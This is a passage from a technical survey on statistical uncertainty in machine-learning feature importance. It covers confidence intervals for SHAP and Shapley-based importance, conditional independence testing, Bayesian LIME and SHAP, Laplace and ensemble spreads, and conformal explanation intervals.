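where $\bar f(x_{-j})$ is the average of $f_0$ over the distribution of $X_j$ alone. For the linear effect, the result is $b^2$ at any correlation below 1, so the coefficient of 2 gives 4.

The measure is hard to estimate because its formula uses $f_0$ at combinations of inputs that rarely occur. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore estimate it with semiparametric models, which restrict how $X_j$ enters. If $X_j$ is an exact copy of another input, these combinations never occur, and no amount of data can determine the measure. The measure is also an average of squares, so it has the same degenerate null as leave-one-out importance.

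### No test works without assumptions

All these tests rely on assumptions about the functions or distributions that the analyst has to estimate. Shah and Peters (2020) prove in *The hardness of conditional independence testing and the generalised covariance measure* that such assumptions are unavoidable. If a test of whether $X_j$ and $Y$ are independent given continuous inputs $X_{-j}$ wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally independent, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are conditionally dependent, so it detects dependence no better than rejecting at random with probability 5%.

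The reason is that a continuous variable can hold any amount of information. If $X_j$ clearly affects $Y$ in a dataset, we can change the digits of another input from the tenth decimal place onwards so that they encode the value of $X_j$. The new dataset looks practically the same, but anyone who knows the other inputs now also knows $X_j$ almost exactly, so $X_j$ adds practically no further information about $Y$. A test that must never reject on datasets like this one can't reject on the original either.

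The result also applies to the mean null. Conditional independence implies the mean null, so a test that is valid whenever the mean null holds is also valid under conditional independence. The result doesn't apply when the other inputs have only a few possible values, because then the analyst can compare cases that match exactly.

The tests in this section rule out hidden digits in different ways. Horel and Giesecke bound the derivatives of $f_0$. Williamson and colleagues require the fitted functions to approach the best ones fast enough, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues need a good estimate of the distribution of $X_j$ given the other inputs.

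Shah and Peters also propose a test, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts $Y$ and $X_j$ from the other inputs and tests whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. These are the same residuals as in double machine learning, and the test is valid under similar conditions on the prediction errors. It avoids the degenerate null because the products of residuals still vary when the input is irrelevant. But it can miss nonlinear effects. In Horel and Giesecke's simulation, the residual of $X_1$ is $X_1$, and the effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ is $X_1^2$. $X_1$ and $X_1^2$ are uncorrelated, so the generalised covariance measure, like the t-test, would miss the input with the largest average squared slope.

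## Confidence intervals for Shapley-based importance

Leave-one-out importance measures only what an input adds to all the others. Shapley values also include what it adds when some or all of the others are missing. The SHAP values in earlier sections described a trained network. To get a population target, we replace the network with the population regression function $f_0$.

Let $v_x(S)$ be the mean of $f_0$ when the inputs in the set $S$ have the values they take in case $x$ and the others are hidden. With $d$ inputs, the SHAP value of input $j$ is

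$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl[v_x(S \cup \{j\}) - v_x(S)\bigr]$$

which is the same as averaging over all orders in which the inputs can appear. The function $\phi_j$ is the SHAP curve of input $j$.

For $f_0(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, the output at $(2, 1)$ is 4. The mean output is 0 when both inputs are hidden, 2 when only $x_1$ is visible and 0 when only $x_2$ is visible. Revealing $x_1$ adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 3. Revealing $x_2$ adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1. In general, $\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2/2$ and $\phi_2 = x_1x_2/2$, so the two inputs share the interaction equally.

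### Two ways to hide an input

Marginal SHAP draws the hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the visible ones. The two agree when the inputs are independent. If the inputs instead have a correlation of 0.4, the mean of $X_2$ given $x_1 = 2$ is 0.8, and only conditional SHAP uses this information.

| Case $(2, 1)$, correlation 0.4 | Marginal | Conditional |
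|---|---|---|
| Mean with both inputs hidden | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean with only $x_1$ visible | 2 | 3.6 |
| Mean with only $x_2$ visible | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value with both visible | 4 | 4 |
| SHAP value of $x_1$ | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| SHAP value of $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The marginal and conditional versions also differ in which inputs they give zero importance. If $f_0(x) = x_1$, the marginal SHAP value of $x_2$ is zero everywhere, but the conditional one is $0.2x_2$, because $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$ when $x_1$ is hidden. A nonzero conditional importance is therefore not evidence against the mean null from the previous section. The marginal version has a different weakness, because it evaluates $f_0$ at combinations of inputs that may never occur. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, the data determine the conditional SHAP values but not the marginal ones.

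Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) study the marginal version of SHAP in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. They note that the original SHAP paper used the conditional version, but most software now computes the marginal one, which some researchers prefer for its causal interpretation.

### From a curve to one number

A SHAP curve gives a different value for every case, so it is usually summarized by the mean absolute SHAP, $E|\phi_j(X)|$, or the mean squared SHAP, $E[\phi_j(X)^2]$. A third measure applies the Shapley formula to predictive power. It replaces $v_x(S)$ with $V(S)$, the best performance any model can achieve using only the inputs in $S$, measured for instance by $R^2$.

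For the model with independent inputs and noise of variance 2, the best possible $R^2$ is 0.5, and the summaries are as follows.

| Input | Mean squared SHAP | Mean absolute SHAP | Shapley share of $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| $X_2$ | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.125 |

So $X_1$ is 5, 2.5 or 3 times as important as $X_2$, depending on the summary. Only the shares in the last column add up to a familiar total, the $R^2$ of the full model.

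### Why averaging a network's SHAP values is not enough

An analyst could compute a network's SHAP values for a large sample of $n$ cases, average their squares, and divide the standard deviation of the squares by $\sqrt n$ to get a standard error. The resulting interval is valid for the mean squared SHAP of that network, but usually not for that of $f_0$.

Suppose regularisation has shrunk the network to $0.95f_0$. Its root mean squared error is only 0.07, but every SHAP value is 5% too small, so the mean square for $X_1$ is 1.128 instead of 1.25. With 10,000 new cases, the interval runs from 1.08 to 1.17, and more cases would only narrow it around 1.128.

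The plug-in bias is proportional to the network's error. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the bias would become negligible only if the error shrank faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is generally impossible even for a correctly specified parametric model. Leave-one-out importance avoids the problem because the best predictor maximises performance, but the best predictor does not similarly maximise the size of a SHAP value.

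### A score with two corrections

Whitehouse and colleagues remove the bias with an orthogonal score. For the mean squared SHAP of one input, it uses two independent cases, $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$:

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + \hat\gamma(X)\bigl[\psi(X, X'; \hat f) - \hat\phi(X)\bigr] + \hat\alpha(X')\bigl[Y' - \hat f(X')\bigr]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the fitted regression and $\hat\phi$ is the fitted SHAP curve. $\psi(X, X'; \hat f)$ is the SHAP value of $\hat f$ for case $X$ when every hidden input takes its value from a second case $X'$. Averaging it over many $X'$ gives the ordinary SHAP value of $\hat f$ for $X$.

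The middle term corrects errors in the fitted curve. Its weight $\gamma$ is $2\phi$, the derivative of $\phi^2$. If $\hat f$ is perfect and $\hat\phi$ is 5% too small, this term adds 0.119 on average in the example and raises the estimate from 1.128 to 1.247. The last term corrects errors in the regression by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. For $X_1$ in the example, the correct weight is $\alpha(x) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2/2$. If $\hat f$ is 5% too small and the curve and both weights inherit the error, the middle term averages zero and the last term adds 0.119. The remaining bias is 0.003 in both cases.

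The standard error rises from 0.023 to 0.042 because the estimate now also depends on the noise in the outcomes and on which cases supply the hidden values. The corrected interval, about 1.16 to 1.33, contains the true value.

Whitehouse and colleagues use all the data by averaging the score over every pair of cases, with each case taking both roles. This average is called a U-statistic. With 10,000 cases, there are about 50 million pairs, but they are far from independent because each case appears in 9,999 of them. The standard error therefore comes from the influence function and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of cases.

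The theorem requires $\hat f$, $\hat\phi$ and the two weights to be estimated from separate data. The error in the SHAP curve must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and certain products of errors faster than $n^{-1/2}$. One of these products involves the error of $\hat f$ on recombined cases, which take some inputs from one person and the rest from another. An ordinary test set contains no such cases, so a low test loss doesn't show that the network is accurate on them.

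### The kink in the mean absolute value

The slope of the absolute value jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at zero. The weight in the middle term would be the sign of $\phi$, which a tiny error in the fitted curve can reverse when $\phi$ is near zero. Assuming that the SHAP value is never close to zero would avoid this problem, but Whitehouse and colleagues reject that assumption as unrealistic because an input may be irrelevant for part of the population.

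They replace $|u|$ with the smooth function

$$|u| \tanh(\beta|u|)$$

where $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With $\beta = 20$, a SHAP value of 0.5 remains 0.5 to many decimals, while one of 0.02 becomes 0.008. The largest possible error is $0.28/\beta$, here 0.014. A larger $\beta$ reduces this smoothing bias but makes the function bend more sharply at zero, which amplifies errors in the fitted curve.

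The interval is valid for the unsmoothed mean absolute SHAP if $\beta$ grows at a suitable rate. When the nonzero SHAP values have a bounded density near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, which requires the error in the fitted curve to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$. At 10,000 observations, $n^{-3/8}$ is about 0.03, while the corresponding rate for the mean square, $n^{-1/4}$, is 0.1. The mean absolute SHAP is the more popular summary, so the stricter requirement applies to much of current practice.

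### Inputs that cannot be recombined

The marginal version mixes inputs from different people, and the theory requires these mixtures to resemble real cases. For every set $S$, let

$$\omega_S(x) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{-S})}{p(x)}$$

be the density of $x$ among recombined cases divided by its density among real ones. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that each kind of case can occur wherever the other can, and that $\omega_S$ has a finite moment of some order above two. They also assume a bounded outcome, though they say that moment conditions can usually replace this.

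Age and years of employment violate the first requirement because recombining their values can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. No amount of data on real people determines $f_0$ for such a person.

A violation can be much less obvious. For two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the mean of $\omega^2$ is $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{1 - 4\rho^2}$, which is 1.4 at $\rho = 0.4$, 3.8 at 0.49, and infinite from 0.5 upwards. Every combination of values can occur, but some are so rare among real cases that the weights in the last correction become too variable. Correlations of 0.5 are common in observational data, although Whitehouse and colleagues call the moment condition mild.

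### What the experiments test

Whitehouse and colleagues' experiments measure the accuracy of a learned SHAP curve but not how often the confidence intervals contain the true value, so the support for the intervals comes from the large-sample theorems.

The data have five correlated normal inputs and a nonlinear outcome, and the target is the SHAP curve of the second input at 200 points. The first network learns the regression and the second learns the curve, each with three hidden layers of 128 units. The naive method trains the second network on SHAP values computed from the first. The orthogonal method adds a correction to the training loss, similar to the last term of the score. Each method either divides the data between the networks or uses all the data for both.

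When the orthogonal method used all the data twice, its mean squared error fell from 0.681 at 500 observations to 0.141 at 20,000. When the naive method used divided data, its error fell from 1.745 to 0.288 over the same range. These versions differ in both the correction and the amount of data per network, so the gap is not due to the correction alone, although Whitehouse and colleagues report that the correction consistently helped.

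The theorem's rate condition also appears hard to meet. Between the smallest and largest samples, the root mean squared error of the better method shrank roughly as $n^{-0.21}$, but the intervals for the mean square require it to shrink faster than $n^{-0.25}$. With only six random seeds, that difference is within sampling error, though the observed rate looks further from the $n^{-3/8}$ needed for the mean absolute SHAP. The theory for learning the curve also requires bounded density ratios, and the simulated inputs violate this because the ratio is unbounded for any correlated normal inputs. The correction still improved accuracy in these simulations.

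### When the true importance is zero

If an input is irrelevant to $f_0$, its marginal SHAP curve is zero everywhere. This is the degenerate null again, so the usual normal interval may fail.

Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum $c$ for the estimated standard deviation. The interval then extends at least $1.96c/\sqrt n$ on either side of the estimate, and its coverage for an irrelevant input approaches 100%. With $c = 1$ and 10,000 observations, this minimum margin is about 0.02. An input with a typical SHAP value of 0.1 has a mean square of 0.01, so it would usually be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one. The theory provides no rule for choosing $c$.

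### Shares of predictive power

*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) presents confidence intervals for each input's Shapley share of predictive power. An exact calculation needs a separate regression for every subset of the inputs, about a million for 20 inputs. Williamson and Feng instead draw subsets at random, with probabilities based on the Shapley weights, and estimate the best predictive performance achievable with each one. They then estimate the shares with a weighted least-squares regression of performance on subset membership.

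The variance of the importance estimate comes partly from the finite data and partly from the random choice of feature subsets. Williamson and Feng prove that drawing a number of subsets proportional to $n$ is enough for the estimate to converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Far fewer models than draws are needed, because the sampling probabilities favour very small and very large subsets, so the same subsets are often drawn repeatedly.

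The estimator needs no debiasing, for the same reason that leave-one-out importance needs none. The regression error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ for every subset, but the shares use only conditional means, so the method requires no condition on recombined cases. In an application to deaths in intensive care, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates, as expected if they all estimate the same population quantity.

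Confidence intervals for Shapley-based importance can't replace those for SHAP. If $f_0(x) = x_1$ and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.4, $X_2$ alone explains 16% of the variance of $f_0$ and gets a Shapley share of 8%, although its marginal SHAP curve is zero.

### The curve at one point, and a smoothed curve

A doctor may want an interval for the SHAP value of one patient profile. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, *Shapley Curves* (Miftachov et al., 2024) provides one using kernel smoothing, which averages over cases near the chosen point. Few cases are near any one point, so the interval shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. For comparison, the usual rate for estimating a twice-differentiable function of five inputs is $n^{-2/9}$, which is about 0.13 at 10,000 observations, where $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01. The method also needs smoothness assumptions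 and either a regression for every subset of inputs or knowledge of their conditional densities.

Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2025), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, recover the $1/\sqrt n$ rate by changing the estimand. They study how much each characteristic contributes to differences in a treatment effect, using conditional Shapley curves, and they show that the same approach works for ordinary regression. Instead of the curve $\phi_j$ itself, they estimate the smoothed version

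$$\phi_j^K(x) = E\bigl[K(x, X)\,\phi_j(X)\bigr]$$

where $K$ is a kernel that gives more weight to cases near $x$.

The smoothed curve makes it possible to test whether importance is zero. Its estimate can err in either direction, so it has ordinary sampling error even when the true curve is zero, whereas a squared quantity has no first-order variation at zero. The bootstrap estimates how large the estimated curve can get by chance when the true curve is zero, and the test rejects zero importance if the observed curve is larger than that.

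Whitehouse and colleagues describe the smoothed curve as a projection and warn that it may be far from the true one. This matters less for the test, because with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian on a bounded domain, the smoothed curve is zero only if the original is. But smoothing can shrink a real effect almost to zero. For example, if inputs are spread evenly and a Gaussian kernel has a standard deviation of 0.2, smoothing leaves $\sin(\pi x)$ with about 82% of its height and $\sin(5\pi x)$ with less than 1%. Confidence intervals for the size of the importance also refer to the smoothed curve rather than the original, a limitation that Morzywołek and colleagues acknowledge.

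In 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, with 250 to 2,000 observations, their test controlled the rate of false rejections but had low power in small samples. A competing leave-one-out method rejected true null hypotheses too often. It was also worse at detecting smooth effects, but better at detecting rapidly oscillating ones.

They then applied the test to 597 previously infected people in a randomised trial of a COVID-19 vaccine. The Shapley measure gave evidence that the vaccine's effect on later antibody levels varied with country and with antibody levels before vaccination; people who started with fewer antibodies gained more.

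| Work | Estimand | Rate | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Mean squared or mean absolute marginal SHAP | $1/\sqrt n$ | Recombined cases that resemble real ones; accurate regression and SHAP curve |
| Williamson and Feng | Shapley share of the best achievable performance | $1/\sqrt n$ | Accurate regression for every subset of inputs |
| Miftachov and colleagues | SHAP curve at one point | Slower than $1/\sqrt n$ | Smoothness; a regression for every subset or known conditional densities |
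| Morzywołek and colleagues | Kernel-smoothed conditional Shapley curve of a treatment effect | $1/\sqrt n$ | Measured confounders and overlap; accurate estimates of the treatment effect and of kernel averages given each subset |

### Is the Shapley average worth estimating?

A valid confidence interval for a Shapley value is of little use if the Shapley value isn't a useful measure of importance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the rules behind Shapley values, which were designed for dividing a payoff among players, don't suit the purposes for which people use feature importance. It cautions against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

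In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman object to the Shapley value's averaging over submodels, because they see no clear reason to define an input's importance through all of them. In their later paper, *Feature Importance* (2023), they add that Shapley values take a lot of computation, are hard to interpret and are still distorted by correlation. They don't recommend them for general use, but allow for exceptions such as computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs.

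A small example shows how submodels can affect a score. Suppose two independent inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 except when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. In the case $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees an output of 1, so one could say that $x_2$ plays no part. But its SHAP value is $-1/8$, because learning $x_2 = 1$ before $x_1$ lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions of yes-or-no inputs, an input that appears in none of the minimal rules that guarantee the output can even get a higher score than an input that appears in at least one.

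Williamson and Feng argue that Shapley shares handle correlated inputs sensibly. If the only two inputs are exact copies, each gets half of the explained variance instead of the zero that leave-one-out importance assigns. This is an improvement, but with ten identical inputs, each would get only a tenth. The importance of a blood test would then depend on how many near-duplicates the hospital recorded. Morzywołek and colleagues likewise note that the Shapley measure is necessarily small for a variable that is highly correlated with many others.

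With Shapley weights, the average over submodels is the predictive power we expect to gain by adding a measurement when we don't know which others will be available. It assumes that every number of other measurements, from none to all, is equally likely. This could help a hospital decide what to measure in clinics with very different equipment. If every clinic already has all the other measurements, leave-one-out importance describes the gain better. For cases in between, analysts can choose weights that match the combinations they expect, and Morzywołek and colleagues' tests and intervals work for any fixed choice of weights.

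## Uncertainty in the explanation of a single prediction

An importance score averaged over all patients is of little use to a doctor interpreting the prediction for one patient. Several methods put an interval around each score that explains a single prediction. Some intervals reflect only the random sampling inside the explanation method, others reflect uncertainty about the network's weights, and a few are meant to capture uncertainty about the regression function $f_0$ behind the data.

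### Random queries to a fixed network

LIME fits its regression to a random set of altered copies of the input. A second run uses different copies and returns different coefficients, even though the network's output for any given copy is always the same. The coefficients change because the output is not exactly linear in the on-off variables that record which parts of the input are visible, and the deviations from linearity differ between sets of copies. SHAP values also vary between runs when the software evaluates only a random sample of the possible combinations of visible parts.

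Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the deviations as errors in a Bayesian regression. For an altered copy $z$ with closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$, the model is

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z' + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

where $z'$ is the list of on-off variables. With a weak prior, the posterior distribution of the coefficients $\phi$ is centred on the ordinary LIME scores. Its middle 95% is a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. This method is called BayesLIME, and the version with SHAP's weights is BayesSHAP. Neither needs any queries beyond those that LIME or SHAP already makes.

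If each part of the input is visible in half of the copies, the variance of each score is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi_j) \approx \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi N}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\bar\pi$ is their average closeness weight and $s^2$ is the average squared deviation from the line, weighted by closeness. With $s = 0.2$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, 100 copies give an interval of plus or minus 0.11, and 400 copies halve it.

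An analyst can turn the formula around to choose the number of copies. A first batch of perhaps 200 provides estimates of $s$ and $\bar\pi$, and a margin of plus or minus $h$ then requires

$$N = \frac{4s^2 \times 1.96^2}{\bar\pi h^2}$$

copies in total. In the example, a margin of 0.02 needs about 3,070. Slack and colleagues describe their version in terms of the interval's width, but the algebra makes it the half-width, so an interval with that total width needs four times as many copies. For images of the digit 4, the number required ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the desired precision.

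They also need fewer queries because they choose the copies for which the current fit predicts the model's output least precisely. For images of French bulldogs, about 300 queries chosen this way came as close to a 10,000-copy explanation as 450 queries did without this selection.

The deviations may not be normal, and their variance may not be inversely proportional to closeness, so Slack and colleagues tested the intervals' coverage. They took the scores from 10,000 copies as the truth and counted how often the intervals from 100 copies contained them. In 13 tests on random forests, a small digit classifier and VGG16, a 16-layer image network, coverage ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. One explanation for VGG16 took about 20 seconds. With a very strong prior, coverage on digits fell as low as 72%.

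### A narrow interval around a poor fit

In these tests, the "true" score is the coefficient of the best linear fit to the network, and that fit may describe the network badly. Suppose a network detects whether an image is symmetrical, and the image has one mark on the left and a matching mark on the right. The output is 1 if both marks are visible or both are hidden, so hiding only one changes it from 1 to 0.

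If all four combinations are equally likely and have equal weight, the best linear fit is a constant of 0.5 with a coefficient of zero for each mark. The deviations are always 0.5 or $-0.5$, so the formula gives a variance of $1/N$. The interval is about ±0.20 with 100 copies, ±0.02 with 10,000 and ±0.002 with a million, so it keeps narrowing around zero even though the output depends entirely on the two marks. The SHAP values are also zero, because revealing a mark lowers the output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second.

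Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero as the number of copies grows, while the estimated error variance converges to the squared bias of the linear fit. They therefore report the density of the error distribution at zero as a measure of fit. In the example, this density converges to about 0.8, compared with 8 for a fit whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The density depends on the scale of the output, so no fixed value marks a good fit, but a user who sees only the intervals cannot tell that the fit is poor.

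For BayesSHAP, a large error means that a sum of separate contributions describes the model poorly. The Shapley values can still be correct, since the regression would return them exactly if it used every combination.

### Passing noise through an explanation

Uncertainty about the input or the weights also makes an explanation uncertain, even if the explanation method involves no sampling. Let $e(u)$ be the list of scores as a function of the uncertain quantities $u$, and let $J$ be the matrix of its partial derivatives. For a small error $\Delta$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

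$$e(u + \Delta) \approx e(u) + J\Delta, \qquad \text{Var}(e) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

because a linear function of $\Delta$ has exactly this variance. If all the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the result is $\sigma^2 JJ^\top$.

For the one-unit network $v\max(0, wx)$ from earlier, the gradient explanation at positive $x$ is $wv$. Its derivatives with respect to $w$ and $v$ are $v$ and $w$, respectively. The table compares the first-order standard deviation with the actual one. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 except in the last row.

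| What is uncertain | First-order standard deviation of the gradient | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $(2,3)$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Weights $(6,1)$ | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Input, at $x = 1$ | 0 | practically 0 |
| Input, at $x = 0.05$ | 0 | 2.8 |
| Input, at $x = 0$, with noise of any size | undefined | 3 |

The approximation works well for the weights, but for the input it fails near the kink at zero, where the gradient jumps from 0 to 6. At the kink itself, half of the noisy inputs give a gradient of 0 and half give 6, however small the noise is.

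In *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025) compared first-order and simulated variances on a digit classifier and a network that predicts the fuel economy of cars. They tested five attribution methods with noise levels from 0.000001 to 0.5 and averaged the results over ten cases per dataset. When they added noise to the weights of the last layer, the two variances agreed for every method and noise level.

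With noise in the input, the results depended on the explanation method. The two calculations agreed for occlusion, which hides part of the input and measures the change in output. On the car data, the plain gradient didn't vary at all under small noise, as in the table's third row. On the digits, the gradient-based explanations varied as much under the smallest noise as under much larger noise, and the first-order formula did not capture this. This plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU, so the images may lie on or very near a kink, perhaps because so many pixels are exactly black.

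These variances measure sensitivity to noise whose size the experimenters chose, so they don't provide intervals whose coverage could be checked. The weights $(2,3)$ and $(6,1)$ define the same function, but adding equal noise to each weight gives their gradients different standard deviations. A standard error for the slope requires a $\Sigma$ that comes from the data.

### Distributions over networks

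Bayesian methods try to supply a distribution over networks, which researchers approximate in several ways. They draw many networks from this distribution, explain the same prediction with each one and report the spread of the scores.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on when the network makes predictions, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The spread across passes therefore depends on the dropout rate. Suppose a model multiplies its only input by a trained weight of 2, and dropout sets the input to zero in 20% of passes and multiplies it by 1.25 in the others. The slope is either 0 or 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1, whether the model learned its weight from 100 cases or a million.

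A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained with different random seeds, usually on the same data, so its spread reflects only the seed.

The Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the training loss. Large networks have too many weights to use the full matrix, so a common shortcut keeps only its diagonal. For the one-unit network with 200 observations, the diagonal version gives a standard deviation of 0.14 for the slope, while the correct standard error is 0.10. The diagonal version is too large because it ignores that an error in one weight can offset an error in the other.

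*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) combines ensembles, dropout and two related methods with several types of explanation. It measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of each score divided by its mean, and reports low uncertainty for guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes back only positive signals. But a low spread can also mean that an explanation method hardly responds to the model. Chiaburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some popular methods gave similar explanations for trained and untrained networks.

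### A Laplace band for voltage signals

In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) studied a network that classifies disturbances in electrical voltage, such as a temporary drop. The network was 98.2% accurate on simulated signals. They drew 100 networks from a diagonal Laplace approximation, computed occlusion scores for each and reported the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles at each time point.

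A proof that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution shows that, at a given point, the score from one more draw falls inside the band with probability $(95-5)/101$, or about 89%. This guarantee only covers another draw from the same approximation. It would still hold if the approximation were ten times too narrow, even though the band would then be far too narrow as well.

A second result separates the sources of error. With probability $1-\delta$, the average of a summary over $S$ draws differs from its mean under the exact posterior by at most

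$$W_1 + D\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}}$$

where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two explanations and $W_1$ measures how far the approximate distribution of explanations is from the exact one. More draws reduce only the second term, and $W_1$ is unknown. For a single occlusion score, which must lie between $-1$ and 1, the second term is 0.27 at 100 draws and $\delta = 0.05$. The average band was less than half that wide.

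The width of the band also depends on tuning. Chen and colleagues multiplied the curvature by $10^{11}$ and chose the prior's precision so that the sampled networks matched the original network's accuracy and confidence on held-out data. This sensibly avoids sampling useless networks, but it calibrates predictions rather than explanations.

Adding noise to the signals widened the bands, but by much less than expected from the loss of accuracy.

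| Signal power relative to noise | Accuracy | Mean width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 98.3% | 0.117 |
| 1,000 times | 50.3% | 0.138 |
| 100 times | 30.0% | 0.134 |
| 10 times | 12.4% | 0.155 |

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding an explanation when the model is uncertain because it lacks relevant training data. The voltage study suggests that one measure may not be enough for this. Mutual information, a common measure of such uncertainty, barely distinguished real power network recordings from simulated signals, with an AUC of 0.55, while the width of the band reached 0.73. For signals with an unusual frequency, mutual information reached 0.65 to 0.70, while the band's width was close to guessing.

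### Is the spread of an ensemble a confidence interval?

The range of attribution scores from five networks contains the score from a sixth network, trained in the same way, with probability 4/6. This probability does not apply to the score for $f_0$, because all six networks can be wrong in the same direction. The spread across an ensemble is therefore not a confidence interval for the true attribution, although people often read it as one.

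Suppose the true slope is 2, but regularisation shrinks the slope of every network in an ensemble, so that the slopes average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 95% of them lie between 1.7 and 1.9. Adding networks gives a more precise estimate of the average but does not move the interval closer to 2. In ridge regression, an extreme case, the loss has only one minimum, so every seed leads to the same fit if training converges. The ensemble then has no spread, even when the dataset is tiny.

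Refitting a model on different subsets of the data can understate the uncertainty in an explanation. Marx and colleagues generated data from 100 linear models with three inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.99, and drew 100 cases from each model. Nominal 95% intervals based on the spread of 100 refits contained the true Shapley-based score only 50.7% of the time. Their average width was 0.25, about a quarter of the width given by a correct Bayesian calculation. The refitted models were ridge regressions, so the result doesn't measure how network ensembles perform, but it shows that such intervals can be unreliable even for a simple model.

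The spread can also be too wide. If the members' errors are independent and average zero, the mean of 25 members has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single member.

### Conformal explanation intervals

To get an interval for the true attribution, we need to know how far explanations of trained networks tend to be from the truth. Marx and colleagues estimate this by creating artificial problems with known answers:

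1. Train a network on the real data and compute its explanation.
2. Draw a random model from a prior distribution, for instance a network with random weights.
3. Use this model to generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
4. Train a new network on these outcomes, in the same way as the original.
5. Record the distance between the new network's explanation and that of the random model, which is the truth in this artificial dataset.
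6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for example 100 times, and take the 96th smallest distance as the margin around the original explanation.

The argument comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on known cases to form intervals for new ones. If the real model was drawn from the same prior, the error in its explanation is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 errors. It is therefore within the margin with probability at least 96/101, or about 95%. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any training algorithm, even one that does not reach the minimum of the loss.

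The 95% coverage guarantee depends mainly on the prior, which has to describe both the possible functions and the noise in the outcomes. The 95% is also an average over the prior, so coverage could be 100% for the smoother half of the functions and 90% for the rest, and an analyst with one dataset wouldn't know which half contains the true function. A Bayesian interval from the exact posterior has a stronger guarantee, which holds given the observed data, but sampling from a network's exact posterior usually takes too much computation.

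When the distance is a simple difference, the margin depends on the real inputs and the prior but not on the real outcomes, which determine only the interval's centre. Two hospitals with identical patient records but very different complications would get intervals of the same width, apart from simulation error.

In the experiment with linear models, Marx and colleagues compared this method with their other two. They also tested the case where the true coefficients average 1 but the prior has a mean of 0.

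| Interval | Coverage with the correct prior | Coverage with the wrong prior mean | Mean width with the correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with near-minimal loss | 100% | uses no prior | 3.93 |
| Exact Bayesian posterior | 95.0% | 75.1% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 98.7% | 1.05 |

The conformal interval probably remained valid under the wrong prior because the error of a linear regression hardly depends on the true coefficients. Some functions may be much harder for a network to learn than others, so a conformal interval for a network may not remain valid under a wrong prior.

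### Digits and other real data

Marx and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They explained each prediction with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for networks, and calculated a conformal interval for every pixel. Their pictures show the intervals narrowing quickly as the training set grows, and the researchers describe the uncertainty as negligible at 10,000 images.

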